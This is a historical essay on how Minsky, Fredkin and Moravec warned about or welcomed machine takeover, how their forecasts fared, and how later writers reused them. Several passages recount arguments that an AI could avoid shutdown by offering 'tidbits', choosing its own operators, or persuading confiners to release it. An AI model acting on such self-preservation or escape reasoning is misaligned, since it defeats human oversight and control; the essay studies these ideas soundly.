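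A case from the 1960s supports both sides. In the introduction to a 1960 paper, which the blog Afflictor reprints, Minsky wrote that an era was beginning that intelligent machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. Four years later the journalist Gilbert Burck told *Fortune* readers that AI researchers foresaw "an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". The wording is so close that Burck probably took it from Minsky and dropped the "quite possibly". According to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024), Burck then added his own warning that machines would "beguile" people into giving up their duty to make important moral and social decisions. Burck made the prediction sound more certain and more dangerous, but Minsky had already written that machines might dominate.

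### Minsky

Darrach added drama to Minsky's remarks by introducing them with the warning that the godsend might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that runs out of control. But Minsky returned to this fear repeatedly in the rest of his work, which suggests that it did not come from Darrach.

Minsky sometimes joked about the subject. In the 1960 paper he imagined a visitor from another planet who is puzzled by what people say about computers. Some warn the visitor that the machines must be restrained, in case they overwhelm people by might, by persuasion, or by revealing truths too terrible to bear. Others complain that the machines are slavishly obedient and dull. Minsky was making fun of both groups, but in the same technical paper he also thought it quite possible that machines would dominate the coming era.

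In 1976 Minsky raised the danger in a paper for a study of the future. McCarthy, who commented on a draft that September, complained that Minsky had promised to discuss the problems and promises of AI but had mostly recounted the opinions of science-fiction writers. One of their stories was about HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*. McCarthy answered that people should distinguish between programs that give advice and programs with the power to act, and should not give that power to a program they do not understand well. His complaint suggests that Minsky cared enough about the subject to raise it with colleagues but had not worked out much to say about it.

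At about the same time, Minsky gave McCorduck a more serious statement for *Machines Who Think*. Some people had told him to work on poverty and famine instead of AI. He replied that some people should worry about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day" or one of the best events in the universe. Someone who prepared for a disaster decades ahead might be the only person able to help when it came. This is the best evidence from the 1970s that he meant to warn. He told people what to do about the risk, and the statement has little shock value because he did not set a date or predict that the disaster would happen.

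Yet Minsky could also pass up an excellent opportunity to warn or shock the public. In 1981 the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who had known him for more than thirty years, wrote a long profile of him for *The New Yorker*. Minsky talked about crayfish, chess, children and the history of his laboratory, but not about machines taking control. At the end he said he hoped to build a set of learning programs that could together work out how to improve themselves, and called this his fantasy. Fifteen years earlier, the idea that machines could improve themselves had made him doubt that people could keep control.

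Minsky returned to the danger in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He wrote the afterword in 1983 and revised it the next year. Besides the risk from programs that make themselves more powerful, he described a problem with the people who give the orders. They tell themselves that they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly. He thought they were deceiving themselves, because minds do not contain one pure set of wishes. If a genie offered three wishes, he wrote, a sensible person might use the first to ask what to wish for. People would therefore be tempted to let the machine decide what they wanted, which would make it harder to notice if it began to follow goals of its own.

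Minsky apparently made a similar point in private. In *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, Muehlhauser quotes Eric Drexler, an early nanotechnology theorist whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalled that in about 1990 Minsky said a baby learns language as a step towards getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a step towards winning.

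The figures in Bernstein's profile show why a chess machine could seek so many resources. The surest way to play perfectly is to follow every line of play to the end, and Bernstein puts the number of possibilities at about 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 10¹¹¹ seconds, while the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. To finish in 10¹⁷ seconds, the machine would need 10⁹⁴ such computers, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So however much of the world the machine had already turned into computers, it would still have a reason to convert more, even if it didn't dislike people or seek power for its own sake.

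Drexler published this memory in 2015, when the argument had become common among people worried about AI, so he may have remembered Minsky's version as clearer than it was. But his account fits the afterword, and Minsky had nothing to gain by saying this to a student.

By 1993 Minsky had a reputation for provocation. Before the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him that May, a former associate warned Horgan about Minsky's "outrageous utterances". The associate advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark, and not to use it unless Minsky said it three times. Horgan (2026) recounts in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that Minsky predicted machines would surpass people as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan looked for signs of irony but found none. Minsky then called people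 "dressed up chimpanzees" who should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than themselves.

He could also be funny about who would survive. In a 1992 interview about his science-fiction novel *The Turing Option*, also on Afflictor, he said that people with enough money might one day move their minds into more durable hardware, but that there would not be room for everyone, so someone would have to choose. "Normally one selects by fighting," he said, and the alternative was a committee. This sounds very like the remark *Life* attributed to him, that people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets.

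The associate's rule is useful even though it was meant for a single interview. *Life* is the only source for Minsky's forecast of three to eight years, and he denied it. His warning about losing control easily meets the rule, because he also raised that danger outside *Life* in 1966, in the 1976 paper, in conversation with McCorduck, in the afterword and, if Drexler remembered correctly, in about 1990.

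### Whether Minsky changed his mind

Minsky (1994) seems to take back the warning in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* He answers that they will, "but they will be our children". Because bodies wear out, he argues, people already replace some organs and will eventually replace all of them, including the brain, part by part, turning themselves into machines. He therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and prefers Moravec's idea that intelligent machines will be humanity's "mind-children". These could think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

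The argument works better for people who have their own brains replaced than for minds that engineers design from scratch, which Minsky also calls mind-children. People can build such a mind without becoming it, so there can still be an "us" who made it and a "them" who may have different goals. Minsky asks what these new minds should know, how many there should be and who should decide, but he does not answer. Ten years earlier he had written that the slightest accident in their design could make them put their own goals first.

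The essay is still not a complete reversal, because Minsky had never clearly objected to machines taking over. In 1966 he doubted that people could keep control or would want to. In *Life* he replied "And why not?" when Darrach asked whether circuits had replaced protoplasm in evolution. He may have cared mainly about what kind of machines came next, and been open to one that grew out of human minds but not to one that turned the universe into chess computers. He ends the essay by saying that people owe their minds to all the creatures that took part in evolution, and must see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". The chess machine would be a good example of such waste, although he doesn't mention it there.

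Minsky's emphasis probably changed more than his views did. In 1984 he described how the handover could go wrong. In 1994 he described how it could go right, but he still advised care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people. His example was a tiny machine that copies itself once a week. If every copy does the same, there would be more than a billion machines after 30 weeks.

Publicity explains little of what Minsky said about the danger. Most of his known statements about it came after 1973, the year he gave up running the laboratory. According to Bernstein, he was tired of writing funding proposals. Minsky also disliked exaggeration by others, and told Bernstein that he had been irritated with Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the Perceptron, for "overclaiming". Minsky and Papert then spent four years working out what such machines could not do,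 though they also had their own interest in the result, since Rosenblatt's followers were pursuing a rival approach to AI.

Minsky wanted some people to prepare for a disaster, but he left little sign that he did so himself, and the 1970 proposal to ARPA contained no plan to study control. Still, **Minsky sincerely believed that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and he meant to say so.** This conclusion is fairly firm because it rests on his signed work, not on Darrach's account. But he warned only occasionally, enjoyed being outrageous, and never made the danger a main part of his work. How seriously he meant any particular joke in *Life* is much less certain.

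### Fredkin

Fredkin was probably not just performing, though his manner could easily make people think so. Wolfram, who knew him for forty years, remembers him presenting outlandish conclusions with "showman-like panache" and calling himself the world's best programmer. But he also recalls that Fredkin held on to his theory of the universe for decades despite Wolfram's objections. Someone who only wanted to shock would probably have changed subjects once the old one stopped getting a reaction.

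He was equally stubborn about AI. He told McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did, and that colleagues became annoyed when he brought up the subject. Some conceded that he was right but thought it would be "a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that intelligent machines were coming. He thought that would be too late, because the machines would improve so fast once they became intelligent.

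Michie had much the same trouble finding people for further meetings, even though respondents to his poll had expressed concern. But Fredkin was exaggerating a little, since McCorduck's book also contains Minsky's remarks about a possible disaster.

Fredkin gave McCorduck another argument, about how little it might one day take to build AI:

1. Five dollars now bought a better machine than five million dollars had bought twenty years earlier.
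2. Before long, a newspaper boy could save enough in a month to buy all the hardware that AI needs.
3. A single "mad genius" could then build an intelligent machine in private, with no laboratory and no government grant.
4. Nobody could prevent this by licensing computers. A worldwide ban on electricity might work, if it came suddenly and carried the death penalty.
5. Only another artificial intelligence would be able to find the genius's machine. Society would therefore have to protect itself with the very thing it feared.

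The first step implies that prices fell a millionfold in twenty years, or tenfold every three years and four months. That is faster than the rate Moravec calculated from transistor prices, which was tenfold every five years. The third step is the weakest, because cheap hardware helps a lone inventor only if the ideas are simple enough for one person to find, or if other people have already published most of them. Fredkin partly allowed for this by saying the genius would rely on other people's work.

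The conclusion was convenient for Fredkin, who loved computers, because it meant that research had to continue. He said that what Weizenbaum wanted was impossible and would mean "bringing time to a halt". But the argument would have been a strange way to ask for money, since Fredkin described big government funding as only a temporary phase. He was also already rich, and he had stopped running Project MAC five years before McCorduck's book appeared.

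Fredkin also rejected more comfortable answers. McCarthy had suggested asking an intelligent machine what to do about the dangers, and Fredkin replied that this assumes the good guys will have one first. He explained how a machine might stop people from switching it off. Whatever its real motives, it could "toss us a few tidbits", such as the cure for a disease, to give the people with access to the plug a reason to leave it in.

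Unlike Minsky, Fredkin proposed to do something about the danger, although the international laboratory he wanted never existed. He wanted people to develop AI for everyone's benefit before somebody else developed it in secret. He had never asked them to stop working on it, so his later prize for a chess program that could beat the world champion did not contradict his fears.

Fredkin was the most determined of the three to warn people. He almost certainly meant his warnings, but it is less certain how often he gave them in public, because he published so little and most of what survives from the 1970s comes from his conversations with one author.

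### Moravec

Moravec wrote the essays himself, so any drama in them is his and not a journalist's. In the introduction to the 1978 version he calls intelligent machines "the final step in a revolution in the nature of life". He expected that evolution through DNA, mutation and natural selection might give way completely to much faster cultural and technological change.

He had a practical interest in some of his claims, because his figures supported the case for buying better computers. A millionfold gap was large enough to explain why programs were so bad at seeing and hearing, and he thought engineers could close it in ten years. If the gap had been much larger, new computers would have looked like a waste of money. That interest does not mean he adjusted the numbers.

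His views on succession would not have helped sell computers, since a university considering a faster machine for its robot cart had no use for a prediction that people would be outclassed. He left the subject out of the essay he circulated among colleagues in 1976, as one would expect if he wanted them to take his figures seriously. He raised it with wider audiences, and was harsher in *Analog* than in his chapter for people interested in space. That could be provocation, but he changed his tone more than his claim. In both places he predicted that machines would inherit the future and told readers to be glad of it.

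Some of the wording was surely meant to tease, such as his offer to help "the egomaniacs among us" by turning them into software. Yet he spent his career building robots, and he kept to his position after it was no longer new or shocking. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, written around 2000, still compares computers with nervous systems and concludes that the difference is no reason to give up. According to a history of ideas about AI risk on LessWrong, he accepted that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but thought society should probably face the danger in order to deal with other threats. That is very close to his 1970s argument that a growing civilisation of machines would have the best chance of surviving a catastrophe.

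**Moravec sincerely advocated succession by machines and was not warning against it.** He made the same case under his own name for decades, and in his essays he called an attempt to stop the machines evil. It is harder to tell how his first readers took him. *Analog* printed his article among science-fiction stories, where readers could enjoy the end of human rule without deciding whether he was recommending it.

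## How the forecasts fared

No machine had matched people by any of the dates published in magazines in the 1970s. Some of the claims made without dates have proved much more accurate.

### The dates that passed

*Life* attributed to Minsky a forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person between 1973 and 1978, but he disowned the words. The colleagues Darrach consulted said it would take 15 years, until about 1985. Both forecasts were far too early. In 1998, Moravec wrote that computers had "barely matched insect mentality" after half a century of development.

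Darrach also forecast that a chess program would "master the masters" in four or five years, that is, by 1975. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs, reached master strength in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon and Newell had expected a computer champion by 1968.

The colleagues whom Michie polled in 1972 did better. When Grace looked at their answers, almost three quarters had not yet turned out wrong. The 50-year mark has since passed, in 2022, so about 59 per cent of the answers named a date that is now in the past. Still, a respondent who chose 50 years was off by far less than a researcher who told Darrach 15 years.

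Moravec forecast the price of hardware, and his later papers record enough prices to check his forecasts. In the 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at about a million PDP-10s, which comes to a trillion operations a second. The last column gives the approximate price of that much computing power at each forecast's target date.

| Forecast | Due | Expected price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
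| Moravec in *Analog* | 1988 | $1 million | $1 billion or more |
| Moravec in the *Endless Frontier* chapter | 1998 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Moravec in *Analog* | 2003 | That of a pocket calculator | $600,000 (in 2004) |

The figure for 1988 is based on the price of one MIPS (a million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. According to Moravec, one MIPS cost $10,000 in a mid-1980s workstation and $1,000 in a cheap personal computer in 1990. A million MIPS would therefore have cost between $1 billion and $10 billion in 1988. Buying in bulk would have lowered the price, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

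The *Analog* forecast failed mainly because the expected hundredfold fall in prices over five exceptional years never happened. The price of one MIPS fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990, which is close to the tenfold fall every five years that he had considered normal. His starting price was also too low. A complete computer with the power he thought $1,000 nearly bought in 1976 did not reach that price until 1990.

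In the *Endless Frontier* chapter he correctly assumed only the normal rate. The biggest experimental computers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and did a few million MIPS, or roughly a million MIPS for $10 million. Six years later, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second. At that price, a trillion operations a second, or a million MIPS, cost about $600,000. The million-dollar machine forecast for 1988 arrived around 2003, 15 years late.

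Yet no computer of 1998 thought like a person. Moravec said that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to making one artificial human when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". This is plausible, but it means his accurate price forecast did not test his more important claim, that AI lacked little except computing power.

### How Moravec's dates moved

By 1998 Moravec had also decided that the brain was a hundred times as powerful as he had first thought. He described the changes in a note of 2004:

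| Time of forecast | Brain, in operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

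The paper of 1998 gives nearly the same date as the last row, "before 2030". Its estimate of the brain starts from the retina again, but with a different conversion:

1. The retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina. It should therefore take 100 trillion instructions a second.

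In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the switch raised his estimate tenfold. But a larger neuron does not necessarily compute more. His volumes are also doubtful, because he took the retina to be less than a centimetre square, while a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At the half-millimetre thickness he gave, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and his method would yield less than 3 trillion instructions a second, not far above his 1970s estimate.

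Moravec thought that Deep Blue supported the higher figure. Its special chips examined 200 million chess positions a second, which would have taken an ordinary computer about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a person. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. However, he had no independent measure of how much of Kasparov's brain was useful for chess. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing to win, a third would have sounded plausible as well.

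In 1974 Moravec had seen transistor prices fall a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the computing needed to match a brain accounts for only ten years of the delay. Most of the delay came from lowering the price he thought people would pay. Going from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 requires prices to fall three-millionfold, which takes about 32 years. Together, the two changes move his first date from 1984 to 2026.

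AI never received funding on the scale of the Apollo project. From 1960 to 1990, the computing power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), while computing power in general grew a hundred thousandfold. More laboratories shared the money and bought cheaper machines. Some researchers also still believed that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998.

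Moravec's view of the pace of hardware changed less, and in the opposite direction. He now thought computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end around 2016 at the 12-month rate, 2024 at the 18-month rate and 2033 at the two-year rate.

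Moravec's forecast for the 2020s has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, can in principle do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. It reaches this speed only when performing the same operation on many numbers at once, so it is not quite the all-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. Still, he was within a few years on the date and about a factor of two on the price, whereas his earlier forecast in *Analog* was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

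### Machines that help to improve machines

Good, Minsky, Fredkin and Moravec all expected machines to help build better ones, and by late 2026 machines were doing so. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. It looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance had probably caused most of the speed-up.

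The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* suggests another explanation for faster progress, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. That cannot easily explain all of METR's result, because the first reasoning models had been out for about a year when METR's comparison period ended.

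Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
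2. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the pace then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. These numbers are relevant to the weak point in Good's argument, which is whether designers get better faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. A tenfold gain in labour that only doubles the pace suggests steeply diminishing returns. But better models can raise the gain again, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the following year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which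 is about as fast as the rise in *Life*.

But people still run Anthropic, so this is not yet the spiral Darrach described, in which one computer designs and builds the next. Cotra compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Moravec came closer in the 1970s when he expected big computers to help programmers.

### Dependence and the cost of switching off

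In February 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department then had to remove Claude from its systems. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told reporters that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other models by September. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

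The department stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month after its deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report drawing on the BBC, attributes the delay to the number of systems containing Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody had officially explained the delay.

Minsky is therefore right in *Life* that an armed force can come to depend on a machine and find it hard to switch off. Yet switching it off took the Pentagon only about eight months, and the soldiers did not have to go without AI, because OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied replacements. Michael's remedy was to use several models at once. This protects the department if it quarrels with one supplier or one model falls behind, but not if all the models share a fault, and it does not reduce dependence on AI as such.

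Today's pressure to delegate also resembles that of 1970. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer was enough to do what took four hours on government systems.

### Monitoring and rivalry

Darrach had also warned that computers might become too complex to monitor. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". This supports a slightly different claim, since measuring is finding out what a model can do and monitoring is watching what it is doing. But someone who does not know what a model can do will also have trouble deciding what to watch for.

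Even well-informed people could disagree about how capable a model was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Secrecy was as much of an obstacle for outsiders as complexity. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Darrach had written about machines that nobody could understand, but had not discussed companies withholding information for good commercial reasons.

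Minsky's other reason for not switching a machine off, the fear of a rival state, is harder to check. The rival he named, the Soviet Union, broke up in 1991, and American officials now worry mainly about China. The United States certainly funded AI partly out of fear of a rival. Moravec recalls that it did so moderately, "just in case", after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In 2026 Michael worried that relying on a model which "hadn't kept up with the frontier" would put American soldiers at a disadvantage. The Pentagon also refused to accept a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons. Both facts fit Minsky's argument, but neither shows a government keeping a machine it distrusts because it fears an enemy. The Pentagon instead gave up a model it had relied on.

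### Errors of timing and errors of substance

Apart from its date, the forecast in *Life* was wrong to expect machines to improve evenly across all abilities. It describes a machine that becomes average at everything, from Shakespeare to car maintenance, and then a genius at everything. But Deep Blue beat the world chess champion at a time when Moravec compared the best robots to insects. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood. The water had covered arithmetic long ago and was reaching chess and mathematical proof, but movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people were high peaks that might stay dry for another half century, until about 2048.

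If machines match human abilities one at a time, there is no single moment when a machine reaches human level, and people can come to depend on it for some tasks while it is still very bad at others. Darrach's account of gradual delegation fits this better than the sudden rise to genius that he quoted Minsky as predicting.

By contrast, Lederberg's forecast in the same article that computers would soon write their own programs was right in substance but decades too early. He was wrong about the method, because current language models learn to program mainly from enormous numbers of examples, not from general rules. Minsky and Papert had likewise assumed that people would write down the necessary knowledge. By 1998 Moravec expected learning to replace this work. He predicted that large computers at the factory would learn from huge collections of data and that manufacturers would copy the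 result into many smaller machines. Companies now produce and distribute AI models in roughly this way.

The forecast in *Life* came without reasons, so its failure mainly shows that AI researchers could not tell how far they had to go. That is also a reason to distrust the article's claim that a machine would go from average intelligence to genius in a few months. Moravec explained his reasoning, so one can find the faulty assumption, correct it and keep the rest of his argument.

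Undated forecasts have an unfair advantage, however, because they can never be proved wrong. Fredkin, for example, said that machines with goals of their own would come sooner or later. If they come, he deserves less credit than someone who correctly predicted the date.

The speed-up at Anthropic also does not prove that the reasoning of the 1970s was sound. Minsky could have been right that machines would help to improve themselves without having good reason to expect it soon. The evidence of 2026 does not test the most serious claim in *Life*, that people might lose control for good, because people were still in control and so the Pentagon could replace Claude.

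## How singularity writers and their critics reused the quotations

After 1980, some writers on AI quoted researchers of the 1970s to show earlier versions of their own ideas, and others to back a warning with a famous name. Sceptics quoted them to point to a forecast that had failed. Moravec did not need to quote anyone because he was still making the argument himself.

### Moravec from 1988 to 1993

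In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec repeated his argument from *Analog* that a culture must keep growing to survive disasters, and concluded that people have very little choice about building intelligent machines.

Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, condensed his case for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vernor Vinge presented his singularity paper there too, but Moravec was not replying to it, since Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), a nearly identical text, dates from July 1991. He gave a timetable:

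| Period | What robots would do |
|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow fixed programs, with about the brain power of a reptile |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse tasks in simulation, perhaps as cleverly as a monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about what they perceive, with most human abilities |
| After 2050 | Replace people in every essential task |

The dates fit his estimates of hardware. He estimated that a desktop computer did about a million operations a second, and he now put the brain at ten trillion, ten million times as many. He expected computers to improve a thousandfold every 20 years, which would close the gap in about 47 years, around 2038.

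Moravec's account of how machines would succeed humans had become gentler. In *Analog* he had called the people in mixed societies a parasitic drag. In the later version, the machines would move production into space and leave the earth as a nature preserve, which they would subsidise. "Meek humans would inherit the earth," he wrote. This is close to Minsky's remark about pets, although Moravec presents it as a generous arrangement.

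He also gave the machines a motive for generosity, which his 1970s forecast had lacked. They would learn people's skills, share their goals and take on their values. The paper describes one way this might happen. At each step of a task, a second-generation robot has several alternatives, such as chopping beef with its right or left hand, each with a number for how desirable it is. After a collision, a "pain" program lowers the numbers of the robot's latest choices. A "pleasure" program raises them when something goes well, and the owner can trigger it by saying "good".

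But a robot trained like this learns to do whatever makes its owner say "good", which may not be what the owner values. McCarthy had described the same problem in 1972 with his example of the reward button.

Moravec's paper cites *Mind Children* but none of his essays from the 1970s. Anyone who relied on its references would have dated his ideas to 1988, the year the book was published.

### Which researchers Vinge cited

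Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been claiming for thirty years that superhuman intelligence was near. Vinge responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The *Life* article appeared during those thirty years, but Vinge mentions neither the article nor its forecast.

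Vinge quotes Good's argument about the intelligence explosion at length. He cites Moravec's *Mind Children* twice, both times about hardware, and Minsky's *The Society of Mind* once, for the idea that a mind consists of many simpler parts. He does not cite Fredkin, Weizenbaum or McCorduck. The only work from the 1970s among his thirty references is a paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Vinge says that recognition of the coming cataclysm spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but his evidence is a story and a magazine column of his own, a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, and a story by Greg Bear. He says science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the impact.

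Vinge may have known of statements by AI researchers that he did not cite. His reference list includes his novel *True Names* but not Minsky's epilogue to it, which he almost certainly knew. He may also have seen Moravec's 1979 article in *Analog*, since the magazine had published one of his early stories.

Some of Vinge's arguments closely resemble Moravec's and Fredkin's. Like Moravec, he thought competition would defeat any ban, because a country that gave up automation would just let somebody else get it first. Like Fredkin, he thought a very clever machine would talk its way out of trouble. He made this second argument in reply to Eric Drexler, who had proposed using superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He argued that after some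 years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to release.

At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking would take less than three minutes of the masters' time, so they would have no chance to follow the plan as it developed. But if they took an hour to reply to a message, the prisoner would wait the equivalent of 114 years for the answer. The prisoner would have plenty of time to think but would learn very little new about the people who have to be persuaded. The argument is better if the machine already knows a great deal about people, as it would if it had read much of what they have written.

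Moravec evidently liked the paper, because a slightly different version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), appears on his website.

### Kurzweil's Fredkin and LessWrong's

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a singularity writer who made prominent use of a saying from the 1970s. He opened *Turing's Prophecy* with Fredkin's comparison of intelligent machines to cranes. The comparison suits a speaker who welcomes the future he predicts, because Fredkin, who had directed a large computing laboratory at MIT, tells the audience that they need not mind being surpassed.

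The passage appears to come from McCorduck's book, which also includes Fredkin's fears. A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about AI, later posted a selection from the book that consists mostly of those fears. No one has shown that either selection misquotes him, but a reader who knew only one of them would get the wrong idea of him.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil has an imaginary reader ask whether people are risking the survival of the human race for the benefits of AI. He answers, "Yeah, basically," and does not dwell on the danger. Fredkin, by contrast, wanted an international laboratory because of it.

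### Muehlhauser's search for ancestors

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which worked on the safety of future AI, and later studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he wrote a series of posts for LessWrong, including *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline from 1863 to 1993 of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe.

The timeline leaves out both the *Life* article and Fredkin. Minsky appears only in a list of further reading, for his 1984 epilogue. Muehlhauser was listing ideas by their first appearance, and by his dating most of what Minsky told Darrach was already old. He credits the idea of a machine takeover to Turing in 1951, the intelligence explosion to Good in 1959, and the military race for superintelligence to two works from 1966.

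Muehlhauser's timeline includes Good's 1970 answer to people who would simply switch the machine off, but it omits Minsky's answer from the same year and Fredkin's argument that one person with cheap hardware might build an AI in private. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Minsky said in *Life* that a country would ruin itself by switching the machine off, so the machine would not have to be cunning if the country depended on it.

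It also gives the wrong year for Moravec. Under 1988, Muehlhauser quotes *Mind Children* for the idea that people may have to rush towards AI to escape other disasters, but the idea had appeared in *Analog* in 1979. As with Vinge, he used the later and more famous text.

A reader asked why anyone should care who thought of these things first. Muehlhauser answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He added that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but that he had found none. So by his own account, the old texts gave him a history of his existing concerns but did not change his mind about AI.

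His selection then spread to LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, which summarizes his series and also begins with the novelist Samuel Butler's warning of 1863. Any early figures that appear in both therefore reflect his choice, not two independent ones.

### Bostrom and the silence of the pioneers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made superintelligence a respectable academic subject with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its opening section covers long-term economic growth and the recent history of AI, according to the discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*. In that history, Bostrom writes that most of AI's pioneers never considered that their work might involve risk, which he finds astonishing.

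Bostrom's claim is nearly right about what the researchers did, since nobody set up Fredkin's laboratory and Michie could not get his colleagues to meet again. But it is too strong as a description of what they thought, because Minsky's 1966 passage in *Scientific American* and the answers to Michie's question about a takeover both show concern. Bostrom could have used the lines in *Life* as evidence against his claim, or explained why he did not trust them.

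Bostrom made much more use of Moravec's argument that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. He took it seriously but objected that, however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it did. The existence of human beings is therefore weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. The objection only partly applies to Moravec's example of the octopus, because octopuses did not have to become clever for people to exist.

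### How the *Life* article comes apart

Darrach quotes the forecast of three to eight years near the beginning of his article and the lines about control and pets near the end, on page 68, so a writer can easily quote one without the other. A sceptic can quote only the forecast, to argue that a famous researcher wrongly promised human-level intelligence by 1978 and that people should therefore not believe the famous researchers who promise it now. Someone who wants to warn the public can quote only the lines about control and pets, to argue that the fear is not just science fiction, because a founder of the field said that machines might take control permanently.

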